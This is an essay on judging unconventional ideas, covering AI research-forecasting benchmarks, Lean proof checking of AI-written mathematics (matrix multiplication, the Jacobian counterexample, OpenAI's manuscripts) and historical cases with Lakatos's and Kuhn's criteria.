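SoundnessBench sensibly leaves out papers whose reviewers disagree widely, because a model shouldn't lose points for disagreeing with one side of a divided panel. But this may remove the papers in which a correct unconventional idea would appear. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 4 for soundness and a third gives it 1. The average of 3 is high enough to count as sound, but SoundnessBench would exclude the paper because the scores are too far apart. Polanyi received a doctorate in Budapest for his theory of adsorption, but the theory was rejected in Berlin, so a benchmark built this way would probably have excluded it.

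An unconventional idea can also pass the filter with the wrong label. If all the reviewers mistake a correct idea for an unsound one, their agreement gets it through the filter, and the benchmark records it as weak. A model that approves the idea then loses a point, as GPT-5.6-Sol did when it disagreed with a false reference answer in physics. The error would be hard to find afterward, because everyone who had read the paper would support the label.

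Nobody knows how many correct unconventional ideas these filters remove. If scientists mostly agree in marking down very novel proposals, as the grant competition suggests they may, false labels would be a larger problem than the filters. In either case, a high score on these benchmarks would show that a model can reproduce clear expert verdicts, which is useful for screening out ordinary mistakes. It would be only weak evidence of how well the model judges ideas that divide experts or that experts wrongly reject.

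### Ratings before and after the work

Experts' opinions of an idea can change once somebody has tried it. Chenglei Si and colleagues had language technology specialists and a language model write research ideas. Experts first rated the model's ideas higher, but the gap narrowed after researchers carried the ideas out, according to *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). People, too, can therefore overrate a model's proposals before anyone has tried them.

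Carrying out each idea took an average of 103.4 hours, so most tests rely on opinions or on experiments that other people have already run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods that researchers had compared on the same benchmarks in conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. A judge read descriptions of the two methods, without the results, and predicted which had performed better on more benchmarks.

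Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs, each including at least one method published after the model's training data ended. The system was right 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right about half the time, and other leading models of the period did little better.

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 25 experts and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs on a topic they knew. The majority of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 27, but choosing those experts required knowing the answers. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction and had not practiced on thousands of past results. The test therefore shows that a specially trained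 model can beat quick expert judgments, but 45 pairs are too few to measure its lead precisely.

Papers usually report experiments in which a new method beats older ones, so a model could score well by guessing which method was new. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older method had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as favoring the more specialized idea. On average, accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where a shortcut would have given the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it would not have. The system may therefore have relied on some of these shortcuts, but it could not have reached 68.5% on the second group by following them alone.

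The strongest check used unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' study. The system compared each new idea with an existing method and was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This result is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than the 77% accuracy on published work.

### A smaller model and its limits

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained a similar result with a much smaller model. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. After training, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, while GPT-5, without this training, did so in 61.1%.

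Both teams showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted its answer as correct only if it chose the better idea both times. A judge that guesses afresh each time would therefore score 25% on average, and one that guesses once per pair and keeps to its choice would score 50%. A score near 50% is hard to interpret because it could come from a consistent judge that can't tell which idea is better, or from a judge that has some ability to tell but whose answer often depends on the order.

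The small model's accuracy fell to 45.7% on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. Its best version reached 49.1% on those pairs, and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. The small model had evidently learned a lot about which methods work better in language technology, but much less that applies to other fields. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, its best version scored 67.5% without further training.

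Mule and colleagues also divided their main set so that the training and test ideas came from the same years. A model trained this way could learn from other papers of the same period which kinds of method were about to succeed, which a real forecaster can't do. One version of the model generated justifications that called an idea more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Newer methods often score higher, so it is reasonable to guess that the newer idea is better, but that would be useless for choosing among proposals that all arrived this week.

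### Choosing experiments and seeing the results

A scientist can also correct a first opinion by running a small experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do this. Its eight tasks posed open problems in AI research, such as choosing the text to train a language model on. The model under test designed an experiment, a separate coding model ran it and reported the result, and the first model then decided what to try next. It could use one processor for up to 40 hours.

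The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding model and the same budget. They compared each model with the best human attempt at the task. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needed 10, the model counted as twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for a person.

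Opus 5 also took the TASTE test and scored near chance, but on four of the TasteVal tasks its efficiency was about equal to that of the best human attempts (1.12 times). A model can therefore be poor at predicting which proposal safety researchers will like and still be good at finding out what works. One likely reason is that TasteVal returns a result after every experiment, so the model can drop a bad idea after a few hours. The subjects also differ, and AI safety research often has no score to return.

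Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the score matters by hiding it on those four tasks. They told the models that a final score existed but not how it was calculated. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see the score. Without the score, the models built their own test in almost every attempt, but the older model's tests often predicted the final score poorly.

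The experts also had a clear advantage in telling real improvements from random variation. In the records that the researchers reviewed, the best experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was real.

### Ideas that change what is measured

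All of these forecasting tests fix the measure of success in advance. This suits a new training method, which can be judged by whether it raises the score. But some of the most important ideas show that people have been measuring the wrong thing. Shechtman's alloy led crystallographers to change the definition of a crystal, so a forecast of how well it would fit the old definition would not have shown its importance. Similarly, a score on the uncorrected version of a physics benchmark can't measure the value of an audit that finds false answers in it.

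Wen and colleagues first used a language model to filter out papers that did not compare methods, including those devoted to "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. This was reasonable because such papers often have no winning method to predict, but it means their 77% accuracy applies only to ideas that accept the existing benchmarks.

TasteVal allowed more freedom, but its participants did not use it to invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by how far each departed from published methods. Some submissions adjusted a known recipe, many combined known parts, and a few changed one of the parts. None contained a part new to the literature. The classifier also found no new parts in roughly 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts, or in the human submissions, 72% of which combined known parts. The human experts'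 results suggest that these tasks reward skillful combination, so the tasks can't show whether models would recognize a more radical idea.

*IdeaTaste*, published in November 2026, comes closest to examining unusual ideas directly. Zhong and colleagues gave six language models the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers people published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which texts came from a model gave the lowest ratings to proposals that resembled no human paper. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that those proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

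The experts are probably right about most of the ideas they rated low, since most unusual ideas fail. But they estimated the chance of success from what their field already believed, so they could have given an overlooked opportunity the same low rating as a bad idea.

Running the experiments would separate the two, but at 103.4 hours each, 1,000 unusual proposals would take about 50 person-years of work. If 0.5% of them were correct, as in the earlier example of 1,000 unconventional claims, that work would yield about five correct ideas on which to test a judge.

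## AI-written mathematics: surprising results and proof checkers

Mathematicians can test a claim without an experiment, but until recently someone had to read the proof. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a German radio engineer who worked on mathematics outside the universities, published a proof of a conjecture by Gauss. Other mathematicians thought it had a gap, and none of them showed that it was essentially sound until after he died in 1965.

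The conjecture is about unique factorization. An ordinary whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. If we add √−5 to the whole numbers, this stops being true, because

6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

and none of these four factors breaks down further. Mathematicians knew nine values of d for which adding √−d keeps factorization unique: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. (For some of them, the system also includes certain halves.) Heegner proved that there are no others.

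Most mathematicians expected this result, but Heegner's argument for it was hard to judge. Birch (2004), in *Heegner Points*, describes the paper's style as "amateurish and rather mystical". Heegner relied on Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, whose subject had been out of fashion for half a century, and by 1952 nobody knew the book well enough to follow his argument. He also quoted a statement of Weber's that experts knew to be false. His proof never used it, but readers had to work through the whole proof to find that out.

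Harold Stark and Alan Baker solved the problem separately in 1966. According to Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner*, mathematicians re-examined Heegner's paper only after that. Birch had heard that it was wrong. He first saw it in 1966, had to read Weber in German, which he did not know well, and had decided by the end of 1967 that Heegner was right, after the other proofs had already settled the question.

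### How a proof checker works

A *proof checker* is a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. Lean is the one most mathematicians use. An author writes the theorem in Lean's language, then a proof in which each step applies a permitted rule to a definition, an axiom or an earlier result.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2 times some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n) by the distributive law. This is even because m + n is a whole number. On paper, a mathematician might just write "clearly" instead of giving these steps. Lean needs every step, although programs called tactics can fill in many of them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains that authors can also build on Mathlib, a large library of results that Lean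 has already verified, and that AI now makes it practical for mathematicians to verify their own papers.

Lean accepts a proof only if a small part of the program, the *kernel*, verifies it. The kernel checks the finished steps in the same way whether they came from a mathematician, a tactic or a language model's guess. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the tactic engine as proposing a proof, which the kernel then accepts or rejects.

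The kernel also doesn't use an estimate of how likely a theorem is to be true. This matters when correct claims are rare. In the earlier example, 5 of the 1,000 unconventional claims were correct. Suppose all 5 have formal proofs, and the checker wrongly accepts one false claim in 100,000. On average it will pass 5 correct claims and 0.01 wrong ones, so a claim that passes has a 99.8% chance of being right, compared with 8% for one accepted by the good but fallible evaluator. A correct claim may not have passed because nobody has written its proof in Lean, as would have been the case with Heegner's paper.

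Proof checkers have faults. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that in July 2026 two of them accepted a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture because of programming errors, which their developers have since fixed. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that this helps much, because he knows of no case where a second checker caught an error the first had missed.

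One of the new kernels, con-leche, addresses part of that objection. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, it comes with a proof that its checking method cannot lead to a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. The program that compiles con-leche could still have a bug, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

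### An exponent of 9/4

The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He extended it to large matrices by treating each one as four blocks, each block as four smaller ones, and so on, which reduced the power of n from 3 to about 2.81.

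| Exponent | Where it comes from | Increase in work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Usual method | 8 times |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 7 times |
| 2.371 | Best method by 2024 | 5.2 times |
| 2.25 | True value, proved in 2026 | 4.8 times |
| 2 | Value many researchers expected | 4 times |

The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries and a method has to produce all of them. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected the exponent to be exactly 2. Better methods had kept lowering the best known upper bound for decades, and nobody had found any reason the exponent had to be above 2.

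In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that a method for matrix multiplication can reach an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The result continued the trend, and people could study how the method worked. Several researchers soon proved it in other ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit algorithm.

On November 24, OpenAI released a surprising proof that no method can do better. Such a proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could compress a certain kind of network repeatedly until the network's cost fell below the minimum shown in companion papers, which is impossible, so no such algorithm exists.

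The manuscript is 111 pages long, and a referee who expected the exponent to be 2 could reasonably have suspected a mistake and spent months looking for it. With the Lean proof, a referee can instead read the formal statement, which Maier found short and clear. It describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and states that the exponent is 9/4.

### A counterexample in three lines

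The Jacobian conjecture was about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much it stretches volume near a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points end up in the same place, however far apart they start, and another polynomial map can reverse the first.

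On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from the post. The map sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, the last expression is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other values are just as easy to check.

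The map was much harder to find, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. The largest of the three polynomials has degree seven, so the determinant could have had terms up to degree 18. Every term except the constant has to cancel, which makes 1,329 conditions. (Tao's post gives 1,299, apparently an arithmetic slip.) A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so three of them have 360 to adjust. A blind search would therefore have been very unlikely to succeed.

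Mathematicians then worked out why the counterexample exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could be the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore produce the same cubic, just as the counterexample sends three points to the same place. As long as the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, it stays clear after a small change which factor was which, so nearby pairs produce different cubics. The remaining step was to find a slice of this space of pairs that polynomials can turn into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao confirmed by calculation that one slice works, but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

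Alpöge's post was at least as eccentric as Heegner's paper, but its style didn't matter because anyone could do the calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map in Isabelle, another proof checker, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They note that Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

An evaluator that relied on what it had learned earlier could still get the answer wrong. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Cook's question did not include the map, and Claude was presumably relying on training data from before July.

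Some counterexamples are harder to check. For decades, mathematicians widely believed a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by constructing, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. Nobody can check infinitely many arrangements one at a time, so this counterexample needed its own proof.

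### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released them because it had found a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The Chinese financial outlet 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) that the company also revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired proofs, and others corrected statements or clarified assumptions.

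About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. This is very weak evidence that the manuscripts with code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had about a 55% chance of falling among those without code. The better reason to trust a Lean proof is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

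The code also saves experts a lot of reading. If an expert needed two weeks to read each of the roughly 400 manuscripts without it, reading them all would take about 15 years. Checking the code can still take substantial computing resources, though. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. The Xena post reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and that the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

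### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean's reference manual warns that the program can check whether a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement." The Xena post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

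People would notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof. As with a false reference answer, the program would correctly check the proof against the wrong statement.

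An expert can usually spot such a mistake in a short statement, but some statements are long. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones, and it calls the proof itself the strongest evidence that they are right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove, but the argument is only probabilistic and the kernel cannot check it.

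Sometimes the code proves less than the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

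For proofs from an untrusted source, the manual recommends writing the intended statement separately. The tool Comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only permitted axioms. This guards against accepting a proof of a subtly different theorem, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the separately written statement.

The written argument can also differ from the formal one. OpenAI has a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop infinite speeds. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two proofs do not correspond. The theorem can still be correct, because an AI system may repair or replace a bad step while translating it into Lean. But mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the written proof cannot assume that Lean has checked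 it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That result covers all possible texts, including ones nobody would write, so it doesn't show that any particular paper is hard to translate.

### Importance, understanding and credit

Lean can confirm that a theorem is correct without showing whether it is important. Heegner's paper also proved results about which whole numbers can be the area of a right triangle with rational sides, as 6 is for the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. According to Birch, this part was clearly correct, but nobody realized that it contained the beginnings of a valuable new method. Number theorists now call the points it constructs Heegner points.

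Mathematicians can also accept a theorem before they understand it. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that a proof extending his own work was correct because it apparently had a Lean version, but he expected to take some time to digest it. That delay may not matter to someone who wants to apply the theorem, but someone hoping to adapt the method has to wait until a person has worked out the idea behind it.

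In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think a badly run effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. According to 金融界, a group of professional mathematicians opposed to AI's growing role went further and called OpenAI's mass release a display of power.

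Checking a proof also doesn't establish who had the idea first. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied this. The Lean proof is equally valid either way, so settling the dispute would require evidence of who knew what and when.

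### Why other fields have no such check

A theorem states only that a conclusion follows from certain premises. Mathematicians can write down all the premises, so a proof checker has everything required to check whether the conclusion follows. A claim about the world also depends on whether its premises are true.

A proof checker can't test whether a proof's premises describe the physical world. In 1982 it could have confirmed that no lattice has fivefold symmetry, but it could not have shown whether Shechtman's alloy had a lattice. It could also have verified the OPERA team's arithmetic without revealing the loose connector, because the team's calculation assumed the old value for the delay in the fiber. The same limit applies to checking the Navier–Stokes proof. Real water never reaches infinite speed, so the theorem is about the equations and doesn't establish where they stop describing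 the fluid.

Software comes closest to mathematics, because engineers can prove that a program meets its specification. But they may have specified the wrong thing, or the computer may not run the program as they assumed. In theoretical physics, a checker could verify a derivation once someone stated every convention, but several of the disputed benchmark questions left one out.

Much less of medicine, history and public policy can be formalized. A doctor's case for a treatment depends on measurements, which patients took part in a trial, and judgments about which differences between patients matter. Nobody can list all of these in advance or derive them from agreed axioms. The AI safety researchers who disagreed about whether a technique would work had the same problem. They could have made their arguments more precise, but they would still have needed to try the technique.

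Even in mathematics, a proof checker can only check a finished proof. Mathematicians have to decide without it whether a half-formed idea deserves another year of work, and whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

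## What the correct ideas and the errors looked like at the time

When no proof checker or quick experiment can settle a question, an evaluator must rely on signs, such as whether an idea explains a lot or whether its author knows the field. The table compares what evaluators could see in each case so far with what it took to settle it. It leaves out the grant competition and the tests of language models as judges because they concerned whole sets of proposals. It includes two mistaken ideas that agreed with accepted views, the sunken land bridges and Pauling's twinned crystals.

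| Case | Evaluator's standard | Main objection | Evidence at the time | Cost of a decisive test | Time to settle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polanyi's adsorption theory, 1914–16 | Electrical theory of matter | No known force could hold several layers | Measurements of gas uptake | Modest, but explaining the force took new physics | 15 to 20 years | Largely right for physical adsorption |
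| Continental drift, 1912 | Known forces, Pratt's isostasy | No force was strong enough | Fossils, rocks, glacial debris | High: ocean surveys, dated lava | About 50 years | Movement right, forces and speed wrong |
| Narrow land bridges, 1932 | Continents stay in place | No trace of the bridges | Only the fossils they explained | High: the same surveys | About 30 years | Wrong, but popular |
| Heegner's proof, 1952 | Experts' reading | An apparent gap | The whole argument | Close reading of an old textbook | About 15 years | Essentially right |
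| Shechtman's alloy, 1982 | Crystals repeat | No lattice has this symmetry | Sharp spots from tiny regions | Modest: better samples | About 5 years | Right, first explanation wrong |
| Pauling's twinned crystals, 1985 | Crystals repeat | The repeating block kept changing | A fit to slightly blurred spots | Modest: better samples | A few years | Wrong |
| OPERA's neutrinos, 2011 | Relativity | The supernova of 1987 | A six-standard-deviation result | About two weeks of beam | Under 9 months | Wrong |
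| AlphaGo's move 37, 2016 | Go teaching | It gave away territory | The program's own search | Analysis by a stronger program | About 3 years | Probably good |
| AI answers in physics, 2026 | Stored answers | They did not match | The written solutions | An expert's recheck | Until the audit | Model at fault in 19 of 308 |
| Jacobian counterexample, 2026 | Earlier failures to find one | Nobody had found one | The formula | A short calculation | One day | Right |

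The critics of the correct ideas were mostly competent, and several of their objections were true. The forces Wegener proposed were too weak, and no lattice has tenfold symmetry. But these objections showed only that an explanation was missing or that a common assumption might be false. OPERA's result also conflicted with an earlier measurement, which was probably a worse sign. Three errors are too few to tell how much worse.

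How strange an idea seemed had little to do with how long it took to settle. Neutrinos traveling faster than light would have overturned more physics than any of the correct ideas in the table, but physicists settled the question in months because they could test it and did. The difficulty of testing an idea doesn't fully explain the delay either. Any patient number theorist with a copy of Weber's *Algebra* could have checked Heegner's proof, but it took about fifteen years to be accepted.

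### How much a sign is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a sign is as evidence. It is the sign's frequency among correct ideas divided by its frequency among wrong ones. A ratio above 1 counts in an idea's favor, and a ratio below 1 counts against it.

Being rejected counts in an idea's favor only if reviewers reject correct ideas more often than wrong ones. People who defend a rejected idea often point out that experts rejected Wegener too, but his case doesn't show that they do. If reviewers reject 80% of correct unconventional ideas and 90% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio of a rejection is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so a rejection counts slightly against an idea. The same reasoning applies to ridicule, since scientists laugh at cranks as well as at future prizewinners.

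Even with much better signs, the low base rate still matters. In the earlier example, 5 of 1,000 unconventional claims were correct, so the starting odds were 1 to 199. Three independent signs with likelihood ratios of 10, 5 and 4 would multiply those odds by 200, making a claim about as likely to be right as wrong.

| Signs counted | Odds that the claim is correct | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
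| First (ratio 10) | 10 to 199 | 4.8% |
| First and second (ratio 5) | 50 to 199 | 20% |
| All three (ratio 4) | 200 to 199 | 50% |

Three good signs bring the claim only to about even.

Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the signs are independent, both among correct ideas and among wrong ones. Otherwise, each new ratio has to be calculated only from ideas that already show the earlier signs. For example, the first sign might be praise from an eminent chemist, and the second might be praise from the chemist's former student. Among claims the chemist has praised, the student might praise 90% of the correct ones and 75% of the wrong ones. The second ratio would then be 1.2 instead of 5, the three ratios would multiply to 48, and the claim's chance of being correct would be about 19%.

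Overlapping evidence can be hard to notice. When Fano and Macchia calculated how probable continental drift should have seemed, they multiplied one ratio for fossils by another for ancient climates. But geologists had inferred some of those climates from fossils, so the calculation counted part of the evidence twice.

### Predictions of new facts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought the best sign of a real breakthrough was a successful prediction of something nobody expected. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he explained that scientists work within a *research programme* rather than testing one hypothesis at a time. A programme has a core of basic claims, surrounded by assumptions that scientists adjust when results don't fit. Every programme faces results it can't explain. Newton's theory did not properly account for the moon's motion when he published it, and a respected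 physicist reported evidence against relativity in the year Einstein published it.

Lakatos therefore asked what the adjustments achieve. A programme is *progressive* if it leads to the discovery of new facts, and *degenerating* if its supporters only adapt it to facts they already know. His main example was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return decades later, as it did after his death. (Lakatos has Halley predicting the return to the minute, which is an exaggeration.)

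This sign correctly sorts most of the historical cases. Sea-floor spreading predicted mirrored magnetic stripes, and Polanyi's theory predicted that measurements at different temperatures would fall on one curve. Pauling had to revise his proposed crystal structure to fit new data, and supporters of land bridges added them wherever they needed to explain fossils. Wegener's estimate of Greenland's speed is the exception, because it was badly wrong but crude surveys seemed to confirm it.

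How strongly a success supports an idea depends on how easily a wrong idea could have had the same success. If a wrong idea would pass a test one time in 50, passing multiplies the odds that the idea is right by at most 50. If it would pass half the time, passing can at most double those odds, however impressive the result looks afterward.

A successful prediction often comes too late to help. Lakatos admitted that his method offers no "instant rationality" and that a new programme may take decades to predict anything successfully. He also thought a scientist could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called this "anarchism in disguise," because Lakatos never tells scientists when they must give up. An editor who has to decide this month can at least check whether the author, like Morley,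 has made a prediction that could fail. Anyone can make such a prediction, so it is a much weaker sign than a successful one.

### Kuhn's five values

Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five characteristics of a good theory and says the list is not exhaustive. The table applies the five to continental drift.

| Value | What a good theory should have | Continental drift around 1930 |
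|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement with observations | Good on glacial debris, doubtful on Greenland |
| Consistency | No conflict with itself or with accepted theories nearby | Poor: it lacked an adequate force and conflicted with Pratt's isostasy |
| Scope | Consequences beyond the facts it was meant to explain | Good: coasts, rocks, fossils and climates |
| Simplicity | Order among facts that otherwise look unrelated | Good, if one ignores the missing force |
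| Fruitfulness | New phenomena or relationships | Little so far |

Geologists could agree with every entry and still disagree about continental drift. Kuhn thought this was normal, because the values scientists share are imprecise and often conflict, so they can't settle a choice the way a rule would.

His main example was Copernicus, whose system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stood still. Which system was simpler depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but Copernicus could explain the general pattern of a planet's motion with one circle where Ptolemy needed two.

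Critics accused Kuhn of reducing science to "mob psychology." He replied that scientists have good reasons for their choices, though they may weigh those reasons differently. He also held that a historian can find people who resisted a new theory for unreasonably long, but can't find a point at which resistance became illogical. Jeffreys, who still rejected sea-floor spreading in 1976, seems to be one of those people.

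Consistency is nearly useless for choosing among unconventional ideas, because most of them lack it whether they are correct or not. An idea's inconsistency may be why the evaluator called it unconventional and gave it a low base rate, so marking it down again would count the same evidence twice. Similarly, an evaluator who has already given an idea credit for predicting new facts shouldn't count those predictions again under fruitfulness.

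### Discoveries that scientists could not use

Some discoveries get plenty of attention but lead to little further work. In 1944 Oswald Avery's team showed that DNA could pass a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. At a symposium on genetics in 1950, only one of twenty essayists gave this finding more than a passing mention. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called such discoveries *premature*, meaning that no series of simple logical steps connects their implications to generally accepted knowledge.

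In Avery's case, the missing step was how DNA could carry information. Biochemists thought it repeated the same four units in the same order, which would make it as repetitive as starch. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. Two years later, Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80% of its DNA enters and at least 80% of its protein stays outside. Geneticists then accepted DNA's role in heredity almost at once.

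Stent also used Polanyi's theory as an example, though he exaggerated its neglect. He wrote that it was rediscovered only in the 1950s, but Emmett and Brunauer had applied it successfully in 1935.

Prematurity explains why scientists neglect a discovery, but it doesn't show whether the discovery is correct. Stent applied the term to reports from the 1960s that an animal could acquire another's memories through an injection of tissue extract. Other researchers had trouble repeating the experiments, and few specialists tried. Stent called the theory behind them premature "whether true or false," and said the same of any evidence for extrasensory perception. He thought scientists were right to ignore premature claims because they would otherwise be overwhelmed by false leads, according to the description of Hook's *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a collection of responses to Stent.

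It is more useful for an evaluator to ask how well scientists have tested the belief that the new idea contradicts. The beliefs that DNA was monotonous and that only a repeating lattice can produce sharp diffraction spots both had weak support. The limit on the speed of neutrinos was much better tested. Polanyi's case was harder to judge because the electrical theory of matter had strong support and was incomplete rather than wrong.

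### Ten signs of a wrong proof

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wanted to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. His 2008 blog post *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* gives rules of thumb that had worked for him.

Some warning signs are in the presentation. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics, or they spend pages on textbook material or philosophical implications. Other signs are in the argument. The authors misunderstand the question, weaken their claim from "we show" to "seems to work," present technical details without a new idea, ignore earlier work, or use methods that look too weak for the problem. The approach may also conflict with a known impossibility result, or seem to prove something much stronger and perhaps false, without the authors discussing it.

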